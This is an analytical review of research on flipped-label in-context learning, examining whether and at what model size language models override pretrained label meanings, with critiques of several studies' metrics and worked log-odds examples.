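Wei and colleagues concluded that override is an emergent ability, one that appears in large models but not in small ones. The best evidence that size matters comes from PaLM, because its three versions had the same training data and procedure. Comparisons between OpenAI's models are weaker evidence, because the researchers had to assume that the InstructGPT and Codex models increased in size from one to the next, and the models could have differed in other ways.

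The largest version of GPT-3 also did not override its prior, even though it has 175 billion parameters, so a large number of parameters is not enough. Because of this behaviour, Wei and colleagues grouped it with the "small" models, which makes the claim that large models override their priors partly circular. Even with correct labels, the model was only guessing on duplicate questions and entailment. It had no reliable answers to reverse on those tasks, so its average after a full flip is weak evidence of how strong its prior is.

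The subjectivity task is an exception in the other direction, because flipping the labels lowered accuracy in every model, including the smallest. Wei and colleagues could not explain why. Perhaps models have only a weak prior about which sentences people call "subjective" or "objective", whereas they have seen many reviews that call a film good or bad.

Results from Kossen and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared entropy under correct and flipped labels at the maximum prompt length. A model with no prior should be equally sure of its answers in both conditions.

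| Model | Extra entropy with flipped labels, film reviews | Extra entropy with flipped labels, subjectivity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2 7B | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| LLaMa-2 13B | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| LLaMa-2 70B | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.39 | 0.23 |

For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2, flipping the labels made a large difference on film reviews and almost none on subjectivity. Random labels reduced the model's log likelihood on subjectivity by 0.39, so it was not simply ignoring the labels there. A weak prior for the subjectivity labels would explain both findings. The model size needed to override a prior would then depend on how strong the prior is for that task.

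The film-review results also contradict the claim that small models don't respond to flipped labels. The maximum entropy for two labels is 0.69 in natural logarithms, so a rise of 0.52 means the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions went from fairly confident to much closer to an even split. Entropy doesn't measure which answer the model favoured, but it would not have risen like this if the model had ignored the flip. Kossen and colleagues state that their results do not support Wei and colleagues' claims about either small or large models.

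The disagreement about large models is partly about definitions. Kossen and colleagues found that several large models predicted flipped labels significantly better than chance, which Wei and colleagues would count as overriding the prior. But Kossen and colleagues required models to overcome the prior fully, and these models remained less certain than they were with correct labels. The disagreement about small models is more substantive, although the experiments also differed in prompt length. Wei and colleagues always used 32 demonstrations in this test, while Kossen and colleagues used as many as would fit. Prompt length matters because a model may need many examples before it flips its answers. Bigelow and colleagues found that a model needed substantially more demonstrations to flip labels for financial news than to adopt a persona.

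A gradual change can also look like a sudden new ability. With all labels flipped, the log odds of the usual answer are $c - dN$. Suppose the prior $c$ is 5 and the combined effect of the demonstrations, $dN$, is 4 in a small model, 4.9 in a medium one and 6 in a large one. The log odds are then +1, +0.1 and −1. Only the large model gives the flipped answer, so accuracy on this item drops from 100% to 0% between the medium and large models, even though the effect of the demonstrations increases steadily. Across many items with different priors, the drop would be less abrupt. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show that large models have a kind of learning that small ones lack.

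Evidence from later small models is mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that even models with 1.2 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks, but *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never learned the intended reversal.

### Why larger models might follow the prompt more closely

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the flipped-label test on open models and proposed a mathematical explanation. They used Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning, on five two-class tasks. Their prompts had 16 demonstrations in total, half as many as Wei and colleagues used, but Shi and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts per dataset and repeated each evaluation five times.

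Larger models again did better with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the proportion of flipped labels rose, while small models seldom fell below chance. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI's and Google's models. Wei and colleagues interpret this behaviour as an ability to override a prior, but Shi and colleagues interpret it less favourably, as a sign that noise in the prompt can easily distract the model.

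They attribute this to larger models using more features of the input. In a film review, words such as "good" and "awful" are useful for judging sentiment, while words such as "even" and "just" are mostly irrelevant. A small model can use only the most important features. A larger model also uses weaker ones, which helps if the task depends on them but lets accidental patterns in the demonstrations affect the answer in more ways.

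Shi and colleagues worked this out for a simplified transformer with one layer. The network multiplies each demonstration's input by its label, averages the results, and uses the average to predict a numerical label for a new input. The size of the model is the number of independent features, $r$, that it can use. Shi and colleagues proved that the best small model keeps the $r$ features that vary most in the pretraining data and discards the rest. After pretraining on long prompts, its expected squared error is approximately

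$$U + \frac{(r+1)C + rU + r\sigma^2}{M}$$

Here $C$ is the variation in the labels due to features the model covers, $U$ is the variation due to features it misses, $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random noise in the labels, and $M$ is the number of demonstrations. A larger model covers more features, so $U$ falls. But it must estimate the effect of each extra feature from the same few demonstrations, and every estimate adds some error.

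Suppose a task depends on only two features, both models cover them, and $C = 1$. With 16 demonstrations, the formula gives these errors:

| Features the model uses | No label noise | Label noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. With noisy labels, the larger model would therefore do worse than if it ignored the prompt, even though it has all the information the smaller model has. This disadvantage shrinks as the prompt gets longer, because the errors in the estimates average out.

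Shi and colleagues obtained a similar result for a two-layer transformer that must decide whether two hidden features have the same value. Model size here is the number of attention heads. If two of eight features are important, the smaller model needs four heads to cover them, and the larger one uses eight heads to cover all eight features. The average squared noise affecting the smaller model is half that affecting the larger one.

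They also tested the idea in real language models by adding an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measuring attention in the final layer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both sentences. This fits the theory, but two models are too few to establish a general effect of size. Attention to a sentence also doesn't show how much it influenced the answer.

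The theory explains sensitivity to noisy labels better than override. Shi and colleagues treat a rising proportion of flipped labels as rising noise, but when every label is flipped, the demonstrations are consistent again and follow the opposite rule. In the one-layer model, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction exactly, whatever the model's size. In the two-layer solution, the heads come in pairs that respond equally to a set of labels and to its exact reverse, so flipping every label leaves the answer unchanged, again at any size.

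Neither mathematical model therefore reproduces the main finding of the flipped-label experiments, that large models reverse their answers and small ones don't. A theory that explains this difference would need to include a prior that demonstrations can outweigh and show why they outweigh it more easily in larger models. Larger models' use of more features could be part of the reason, if it gives the demonstrations more influence overall, but Shi and colleagues' equations do not show this.

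### Newer models and a different kind of conflict

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a different conflict in much newer models that take both images and text. When they showed a model a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs were visible, it often answered "2", the usual number for a bird. They tested whether demonstrations could make models rely on what was in the image.

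The researchers used five tasks: counting legs, naming colours, identifying the shapes of road signs, judging which way an object faces, and describing where one object is relative to another. The expected answer was right for the 650 ordinary images and wrong for the 510 altered ones. The demonstrations came from the same task and had correct answers. The researchers balanced these answers where possible so that a model could not improve simply by repeating the most frequent answer.

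With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open model family, improved by 27.2 percentage points on altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The table gives the change for each task in percentage points.

| Task | 8B, altered images | 32B, altered images | 235B, altered images | 235B, ordinary images |
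|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The two larger models improved mainly on images where the prior gave the wrong answer. If the demonstrations had taught only the answer format, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of image, at least where there was room for improvement. The result for direction is harder to interpret because "up" and "down" were correct only for altered images, so the demonstrations could have helped by making the models more likely to use those words.

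This is evidence that demonstrations can reduce the influence of a prior, and do so more effectively in larger models of this family. It is not evidence that they can reverse a label mapping. The answer "3" keeps its usual meaning throughout, and the model's task is still to report the image correctly. An equivalent of the flipped-label test would require the model to answer "2" for three legs and "3" for two. Wang and colleagues avoided tasks such as labelling pictures of lions "dog" because a model could solve them by swapping words without looking more closely at the image.

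They also found that removing some of the information behind the prior had a similar effect to adding demonstrations. When they blocked the parts of the image representation associated with the expected answer, such as "peacock", the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL improved by 14.2 points on counting without any demonstrations. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts was less effective. The model could evidently already use the visual evidence to some extent, but the prior interfered. Demonstrations did not reliably help it count 8 to 16 simple shapes, a task in which no familiar animal suggests a wrong answer.

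A search of arXiv for papers since June 2025 found no flipped-label test on a frontier model, though it did not cover company reports or other publications. The older results are a poor basis for predicting how a frontier model would behave, because models have changed in more than size. For instance, Flan-PaLM, which is instruction-tuned, followed flipped labels less than PaLM did, but text-davinci-002, also from an instruction-tuned family, reversed most of its answers.

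## Can small models reverse a label mapping?

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Kumar, November 2025) and *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels, largely because they measure success differently. Kumar concludes that demonstrations refine the pretrained mapping but never reverse it.

Kumar tested eight open models: Llama 3.1 8B with and without instruction tuning, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, and three sizes of Gemma 3. The eight datasets covered film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), entailment (SNLI and MNLI), paraphrases (MRPC and QQP), hate speech (ETHOS) and news topics (AG News). Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight demonstrations drawn at random, and Kumar averaged the results over five random seeds. On tasks with more than two classes, Kumar flipped the labels by shifting each one to the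 next class, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business", and so on.

### An override rate that can only be zero

The main evidence for the claim is a "semantic override rate", which was 0.0% for every model on every task. The paper's appendix defines it as

$$P(y = y^* \text{ and } y = \tilde{y})$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the true label and $\tilde{y}$ is the flipped label. Since the flip changes every label, no answer can equal both. If a review is favourable, the true label is "POS" and the flipped label is "NEG", and the model can give only one of them. A model that ignored the demonstrations would have an override rate of zero, and so would a model that followed them perfectly. The zeros therefore say nothing about what the models learned.

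The abstract describes a different quantity, "correctness under flipped semantics", which would be the percentage of answers that match the flipped label. Kumar reports that percentage separately as "prompt alignment". The earlier figures of just over 50% on SST-2 and IMDB are the prompt alignment of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with eight demonstrations.

In the abstract, Kumar also argues that the models failed to learn a coherent reversed mapping because their accuracy fell whenever they followed the prompt more. But Kumar, like Wei and colleagues, measured accuracy against the true labels, so on a two-class task accuracy drops each time a correct answer changes to the flipped label. The trade-off results from the scoring, so it can't show whether the models learned the reversed mapping.

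### What the accuracy figures show

The appendix gives accuracy with correct and flipped labels, so we can calculate what share of a full reversal the model achieves on the two-class tasks. These are the figures for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with eight demonstrations.

| Dataset | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Share of a full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.5% | 47.4% | 0.53 |
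| IMDB | 93.7% | 48.4% | 0.52 |
| QQP | 78.4% | 71.6% | 0.12 |
| ETHOS | 66.8% | 53.7% | 0.39 |
| MRPC | 64.6% | 44.7% | 0.68 |

On film reviews, the flipped demonstrations cancelled the prior on average, and the model's accuracy fell from over 90% to about 50%. The shares are slightly above 0.5, but a difference of two or three points from chance is poor evidence of override. Accuracy also stayed far from the 7.5% that a complete reversal would have produced on SST-2.

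The result was very different on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Without demonstrations, the model scored 40.6%. Eight correct demonstrations raised this by 37.8 points, and eight with every label flipped raised it by 31.0 points, more than four-fifths as much. This looks like task recognition, since the pairing of questions with labels made little difference.

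Kumar interprets the low QQP scores without demonstrations as a sign of a weak prior, which would make the failure to override it more striking. But a model can also score badly because it strongly favors one label or answers in the wrong format. One flipped demonstration raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to 67.6%, so it probably had a usable mapping from the start.

Label frequency can inflate the share for MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs, as it can for the unbalanced hate speech dataset. About two-thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always repeated the more common label in its prompt would have a share of 1.

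### The other seven models

The appendix also contains a result that contradicts the paper's conclusion. The table shows what share of a full reversal each of the other models reached, again with eight demonstrations.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
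| Gemma 3 1B | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

When the labels were flipped, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction tuning, still gave the usual label for 37.4% of reviews on SST-2 and 41.1% on IMDB. Some of its other answers could have been unusable, since the model generated its answers freely. But with correct labels, it made only 8.1% errors of any kind on SST-2. If unusable answers were no more common than that with flipped labels, at least 54.5% of its SST-2 answers followed the flip. SST-2 has similar numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, so a model that always repeated one label would have given the usual label about 50% of the time, not 37.4%. This 8-billion-parameter model therefore modestly overrode the usual mapping, but fell well short of fully reversing it.

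Mistral's share of 0.75 on IMDB is less reliable. Kumar cut prompts to 2,048 tokens by removing text from the beginning, and IMDB reviews often exceed 200 words, so many prompts with eight reviews must have lost their instruction and some of their demonstrations. Mistral's accuracy with correct labels also fell from 90.9% with four demonstrations to 76.0% with eight, so something other than the flip was disrupting its answers.

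On ETHOS, the base Llama, Qwen and the smallest Gemma have shares between 0.74 and 0.81, but this isn't good evidence of override either. Their accuracy without demonstrations was already between 30% and 41%, so flipped demonstrations that bring a model to about 35% have not overturned a reliable mapping. Short prompts also had effects that are hard to attribute to the labels' meaning. One flipped demonstration raised the smallest Gemma's accuracy to 71.0%, while one correct demonstration raised it only to 42.5%.

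Kumar concludes that size made no difference within the tested range. The accuracy figures partly support that conclusion, but the override rate cannot. Among the Gemma models, accuracy changed least for the mid-sized, 4-billion-parameter version on SST-2, IMDB and QQP. Training appears to have mattered at least as much as size. The base Llama 3.1 8B followed flipped labels more than its instruction-tuned version did on every two-class task except MRPC, where label frequency confounds the comparison. Wei and colleagues saw a similar difference between PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

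### Tasks with more than two labels

The share of a full reversal doesn't apply to entailment or news topics, because a wrong answer there isn't necessarily the one demonstrated. Accuracy still sets an upper limit on how many answers followed the prompt. With eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.9% on SNLI and 58.9% on MNLI, which both have three labels. At most 46.1% and 41.1% of its answers could have matched the rotated labels, so the usual answers remained more common. The same is true of every other model except Llama 3.2 3B and the smallest Gemma, which scored below 50%. However, the smallest Gemma scored only about 43% even with correct labels, so it had little performance to reverse.

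The AG News result is ambiguous. The instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell from 85.6% with correct labels in the prompt to 43.9% with rotated ones. The other 56.1% of its answers could all have followed the rotation, or many could have been scattered over the other topics.

These tasks also give the model less evidence about each label. On AG News, eight demonstrations average two per topic, and if all four topics are equally common, about 38% of randomly drawn prompts will lack at least one topic. A model could infer the missing label if it noticed the rotation, but that is harder than learning to swap two labels. Lower performance on tasks with more labels is therefore not clear evidence of a stronger prior.

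### Few examples and a conflicting instruction

Even on film reviews, the models' behaviour was still changing when the experiment ended. The table shows that the models achieved a larger share of a full reversal as the number of demonstrations increased.

| Model and dataset | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned, SST-2 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base, SST-2 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
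| Gemma 3 4B, SST-2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned, QQP | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Both Llama models about doubled their share on SST-2 between four and eight demonstrations. A model must pass through chance accuracy before it reverses its answers, so accuracy near 50% at the last measurement could mean that the model had stopped changing or that it would reverse with more demonstrations. Wei and colleagues gave their larger models 32 demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128 and report that flipping eventually occurred. Their test rotated three sentiment labels, much as Kumar rotated the entailment labels.

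QQP shows no comparable trend. The instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy with flipped labels rose from 67.6% to 74.3% between one and four demonstrations, although Kumar describes the decline across models and tasks as monotonic. Longer prompts might still reverse the answers, but there is no sign in these figures that eight demonstrations came close to doing so.

The wording of the prompts also favoured the usual answers. Every sentiment prompt told the model that it was a sentiment classifier and asked it to classify the review as "POS" or "NEG". Kumar used the same instruction when the demonstrations were flipped, so the prompt asked for one mapping and demonstrated the opposite one. In terms of log odds, the demonstrations had to outweigh both the prior and the instruction:

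$$\text{log odds of the flipped answer} = \text{demonstrations} - \text{prior} - \text{instruction}$$

In the earlier example, demonstrations worth 4 outweighed a prior of 3. Adding an instruction worth 1 would bring the total down from 1 to 0, leaving the model at chance.

An instruction-tuned model might also treat the flipped labels as mistakes and follow the instruction instead. That would be a reasonable response to a contradictory prompt, and it would not show that the model could not learn the reversed mapping. Repeating the test with a neutral instruction, such as "Give each text one of the two labels", would help distinguish between these two explanations.

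### Learning by one measure, failure by another

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets, with up to 32 demonstrations. The models included transformers, state-space models (which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier word), and hybrids of the two. The researchers selected each model's answer from the available labels by probability, so unusable answers could not affect the score, and compared it with the flipped label. All seven models improved with flipped demonstrations, and those with attention improved the most as the number of demonstrations grew.

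But the researchers measured improvement relative to the model's score without demonstrations, which can be far below chance when the key is flipped. A model that normally classifies 80% of reviews correctly scores only 20% when the key is flipped. If demonstrations raise that to 45%, the model has gained 25 points but still gives its usual answer more often than the demonstrated one. A model that lost its old preference and guessed at random would gain 30 points. An improvement therefore shows that the flipped demonstrations had an effect, but not that they reversed the model's answers.

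Kumar's results would count as learning by this measure. Without demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.4% on SST-2, so at most 9.6% of its answers could have matched the flipped labels. With eight flipped demonstrations, 52.6% matched, a gain of at least 43 points. Kumar's own measure gives an override rate of zero for the same behaviour.

A measure based on log odds avoids both problems. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports the margin of the demonstrated label over the usual one for four model sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters. With flipped labels, the margin rose with model size, from −0.03 (almost exactly balanced between the two mappings) to +0.14, +0.35 and +1.05 (clearly in favour of the flipped mapping). A margin of +1.05 on a single item would correspond to a probability of about 0.74 for the demonstrated label.

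The researchers also compared matching prompts with correct and flipped labels to split the margin into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the meaning of the label words. The meaning part was 1.03 times as large as the demonstration part in the smallest model and 0.73 times as large in the largest. If the flipped-label margin is the difference between the two, both parts were about 1 in the smallest model, while in the largest the demonstration part was about 3.9 and the meaning part about 2.8. The largest model would then have been pulled more strongly towards the usual labels than the smallest, and would have followed the flipped ones because the influence of the demonstrations had grown even more.

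## Does the pull of the pretrained meaning fade as examples are added?

Small models were still changing their answers at eight demonstrations, so a fairer test of override needs longer prompts. In 2023, Kossen and colleagues tested flipped demonstrations at every prompt length up to the maximum, as in their random-label test. They counted the flipped label as correct, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score 100%. They repeated the test with the usual labels and with "A" and "B", and averaged each curve over 100 random selections of demonstrations.

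Accuracy on the flipped labels rose above chance in large models, but the models remained less confident than with the usual labels. Their entropy levelled off at a higher value and their log likelihood at a lower one.

The models learned the usual labels fastest, then "A" and "B", then the flipped labels. One would expect this order if the prior helps with the usual labels, is absent for "A" and "B", and interferes with the flipped labels.

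The table compares usual and flipped labels for LLaMa-2 70B at the longest prompt for each task. A positive gap means the model with flipped labels was less accurate, gave the right label less probability, or was less certain.

| Task | Classes | Demonstrations | Accuracy gap (points) | Log-likelihood gap | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 140 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
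| Subjectivity | 2 | 79 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 76 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| MQP (medical question pairs) | 2 | 47 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Financial Phrasebank (financial news) | 3 | 73 | 13 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 45 | 51 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In the first three rows, sampling error could explain the whole accuracy gap. On film reviews, the share of a full reversal is about 0.98 if the model's accuracy with the usual labels was 95%, and 0.97 if it was 80%. The override is more complete than for text-davinci-002, whose share averaged 0.84 over six tasks with 32 demonstrations. The remaining effect is a modest loss of confidence. A fall in the typical probability of the right label from about 0.97 to 0.90 would produce gaps close to those in the first row.

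The results on AG News look different. Accuracy with the usual labels cannot exceed 100%, so accuracy with flipped labels was at most 49%. The entropy gap of 1.00 is also large, since the maximum entropy for four labels is 1.39.

However, the two tasks differ in more than the strength of the prior. On AG News, the model also had to learn a more complicated change from much less evidence. Kossen and colleagues rotated the four topic labels, as Kumar did, instead of swapping two. The articles are longer than the film reviews, so the prompt held about 11 demonstrations per topic, compared with about 70 per label on SST-2.

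### A plateau in a short prompt

Kossen and colleagues inferred from the plateaus that the pretrained mapping seems to have a "permanent effect" that more demonstrations are unlikely to remove. They limited their formal conclusion to the models they studied, but in their closing discussion they say without that qualification that demonstrations cannot overcome the effect.

They could not test the inference directly, because every prompt was already at the model's maximum length. Falcon and the first LLaMa models accept 2,048 tokens, and LLaMa-2 accepts 4,096. That left room for 13 to 140 demonstrations, depending on the task. A curve that is flat over that range could still rise if a longer prompt let the model learn from more demonstrations.

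The two LLaMa generations allow a rough check, since the second could take about twice as many film reviews.

| Model | Demonstrations | Accuracy gap (points) | Log-likelihood gap | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 7B | 66 | 22 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| LLaMa-2 7B | 140 | 34 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| LLaMa 13B | 66 | 26 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| LLaMa-2 13B | 140 | 14 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| LLaMa 65B | 66 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
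| LLaMa-2 70B | 140 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Among the largest models, the longer prompt was associated with much smaller gaps on every measure. Among the smallest models, the gaps were larger, if anything, and among mid-sized models the result depended on the measure. The model generations also differ in their training, so prompt length may not explain any of these differences. Still, the table does not support the idea of a fixed gap shared by all models, and the gap on film reviews had nearly closed in the model that came closest to a complete override.

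### What a lasting gap in confidence means

Even a reliable entropy gap does not measure the strength of the pretrained mapping. For example, that mapping could contribute log odds of 3 throughout while only the demonstrations' contribution changes.

| Contribution of demonstrations | Log odds with correct labels | Log odds with flipped labels | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +7 | +1 | 0.57 |
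| 6 | +9 | +3 | 0.19 |
| 9 | +12 | +6 | 0.02 |

The entropy gap almost disappears even though the prior stays just as strong. The first two values are close to the gaps Kossen and colleagues found on film reviews for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMa-2 models (0.52 and 0.17). The larger model could therefore have the same prior as the smaller one but get more evidence from its demonstrations.

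A gap that stops shrinking may mean that demonstrations with flipped labels count for less than those with the usual labels. With the usual labels, the Falcon models' predicted probabilities on film reviews kept improving in long prompts even after accuracy stopped rising. If flipped demonstrations added as much evidence, log likelihood should have risen faster with flipped labels, because those predictions had more room to improve. At log odds of +1, a small amount of extra evidence raises the log likelihood about 300 times as much as it does at +7. A flat curve for flipped labels and a rising curve for the usual ones are therefore hard to explain by a constant pull alone.

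This argument depends on the curve really being flat. Entropy is a poor test of that because it barely changes when the two labels are almost equally likely. As the log odds go from −0.5 to +0.5, the probability of the flipped label rises from 0.38 to 0.62, but the entropy of a two-label prediction stays within 0.03 of its maximum. Entropy could therefore look flat while the model's predictions are still shifting toward the flipped label. Log likelihood does not have this problem, and Kossen and colleagues saw it level off too. But they measured the gaps in log likelihood with a standard error of about 0.02, so they could have missed a slow rise near the end of the prompt.

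The best test would compare results for flipped labels with results for the labels "A" and "B" at the longest prompt. If the prior had vanished, the two would be the same. The paper's summary tables compare flipped labels only with the usual ones, so the difference also includes any help the prior gives to correct labels.

### Three checks on the explanation

Kossen and colleagues ran further tests that narrow down the cause of the gap. In one, they calibrated the predicted probabilities, and large differences between the label arrangements remained. A bias toward predicting "positive" regardless of the review therefore doesn't explain those differences.

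They also swapped the two authors' names in the private-message task, where there was no pretrained mapping to contradict. Accuracy was very similar either way, and confidence differed only slightly. This supports the explanation that pretrained meanings cause the larger gaps on public tasks. The small preference that remained in the larger models may have arisen because some messages address the other author by name.

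A third test put the answer in the prompt by making one of the ten example film reviews an exact copy of the review that the model had to label. With flipped labels, this single copy improved accuracy but did not make it perfect. Four copies made accuracy perfect with usual, arbitrary and flipped labels, and the models hardly differed from one another.

So the old meaning does not absolutely limit how often a model can give the flipped label. Even in a short prompt, four copies of the test review with that label are enough to get the model to repeat it. But the model can do this by finding the matching review and copying its label, without applying the flipped mapping to any new review. The test therefore leaves open whether ordinary demonstrations, which resemble the test item only loosely, could have the same effect.

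### Telling the model that the labels are flipped

An instruction might remove the conflict without the need for another hundred examples. Kossen and colleagues tried three instructions, each placed before the demonstrations. They either explained that "negative" means positive and vice versa, told the model to ignore its prior knowledge, or told it to flip the meaning of every answer.

The first and third instructions helped most, and the clearest gains were for LLaMa 65B and Falcon 40B on film reviews. These gains appeared only when the prompt contained few demonstrations. As more were added, performance sometimes dipped, and in long prompts none of the instructions helped. With or without an instruction, predictions plateaued below the level reached with the usual labels. LLaMa-2 70B responded surprisingly little to the instructions.

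If an instruction simply adds a fixed amount to the log odds of the flipped answer, it should keep helping for as long as the model remains uncertain, yet the benefit disappears. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the dip could mean the model forgets the instruction. Position may contribute, since the instruction came first and the same models gave more weight to labels close to the query. Another possibility is that the instruction and the demonstrations convey the same fact. Once the demonstrations had made the flip clear, stating it again would add nothing, and something other than uncertainty about the flip would have to be keeping confidence down.

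These models were also poorly suited to testing instructions, because LLaMa 65B and the standard Falcon 40B had not been specifically trained to follow them. The study included no model trained with human feedback. Kossen and colleagues suspected that an instruction could make a more capable model flip all its answers before it saw any demonstrations. They were unsure whether such a model would then learn as well from flipped demonstrations as from correct ones.

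### Flipped financial news in a newer model

Bigelow and colleagues tested a later generation of models on sentences from Financial Phrasebank, one of the datasets Kossen and colleagues used, with the three sentiment labels rotated. They adopted the task from earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues on prompts with very many examples, and measured the probability of the rotated label.

The paper's main analyses use the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its other tests use prompts with 0 to 128 demonstrations, with 100 random sequences at each length. These details probably apply to the flipped-label test too, but the appendix on that test does not state the model or the range.

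The probability of the rotated label rose slowly as examples were added, then quickly, and then flattened. A small model can therefore start to follow a rotated mapping even after many demonstrations have seemed to have very little effect.

Bigelow and colleagues plot the final level, which matters most for the dispute about a plateau, but don't give its value. Their equation for the log odds is more consistent with a pull that demonstrations eventually outweigh than with a permanent limit, because its predicted probability approaches 1 as the prompt grows. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

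That correlation is weak evidence about the end of the curve. The researchers also used activation steering, adding a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards or away from the rotated labels. The correlation covers many combinations of steering strength and prompt length, and most of the variation is between cases where the model clearly follows one mapping and cases where it clearly follows the other. If the unsteered curve had flattened at 0.9, it would still have correlated well with a prediction that continued to 1.

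Bigelow and colleagues also describe no matching run with correct labels, the comparison that revealed the earlier plateau, so the gap between the two conditions can't be measured. A model could give the rotated label a probability of 0.9 after some number of demonstrations, and the usual label 0.99 after the same number of correctly labeled ones. The 0.9 alone would count as a successful override, but the gap would indicate a lasting effect of pretraining.

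The results are therefore compatible. Kossen and colleagues found that LLaMa-2 70B was still 13 points less accurate with rotated labels than with the usual ones after 73 financial sentences. Bigelow and colleagues probably used prompts with up to 128 demonstrations. If the gap closes between 73 and 128 demonstrations, the plateau occurs only in short prompts. Checking this would require testing the same model with both label arrangements and well over 128 demonstrations.

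### When the same examples change the weights

Fine-tuning trains a model further by changing its weights, which in-context learning does not do. It is a useful comparison because it shows whether a set of flipped examples contains enough information to teach the new mapping. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Gemma-2 27B, an open model from Google, in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*.

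The task was Navigate, from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems. The model reads a series of movements, such as "take 7 steps" and "turn around", and says whether they lead back to the starting point. In the flipped version, the correct answer is "No" if they lead back and "Yes" if they don't.

The researchers compared three ways of using up to 150 examples. The first put examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. The second fine-tuned the model on individual examples. The third fine-tuned it on prompts that contained several examples, and included examples in the prompt again at test time.

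All three methods began below chance on the flipped task. With fewer than ten examples, fine-tuning on individual examples had an advantage because it left the model closer to random guessing. With more examples, prompting alone still did very poorly, while both forms of fine-tuning did significantly better and the combined method did best.

Kossen and colleagues found a milder failure of prompting than Bornschein and colleagues, who present their own result as a repetition of the earlier one. In the earlier study, LLaMa-2 70B followed flipped labels on film reviews almost as accurately as the usual ones, and the lasting difference was mainly in the model's confidence.

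Navigate may be harder because the model has trouble judging the routes in the first place. If a model judges 95% of routes correctly, 95% of the flipped demonstrations contradict its judgement, so the flip is obvious. If it judges only 65% correctly, 35% of the flipped demonstrations appear to confirm the usual mapping.

On average, one demonstration adds $(2q-1)\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ to the log odds in favour of the flip, where $q$ is the model's accuracy. This assumes that the model makes a definite judgement about each route and that its estimate of its own accuracy is correct.

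$$q = 0.95: \quad 0.9 \times 2.94 \approx 2.65$$

$$q = 0.65: \quad 0.3 \times 0.62 \approx 0.19$$

The weaker model would need about 14 times as many demonstrations to reach the same conclusion. A model can therefore fail to learn flipped labels on a difficult task even when the pull of the pretrained meanings is not unusually strong.

Prompting also did worse than fine-tuning when the labels were not flipped. Over 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, most with about 150 examples available, Gemma-2 27B averaged 64.2% with prompting alone, 72.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 81.8% with the combined method. Whatever causes this gap presumably also explains part of the difference on flipped Navigate. Fine-tuning could also go through the examples up to 15 times.

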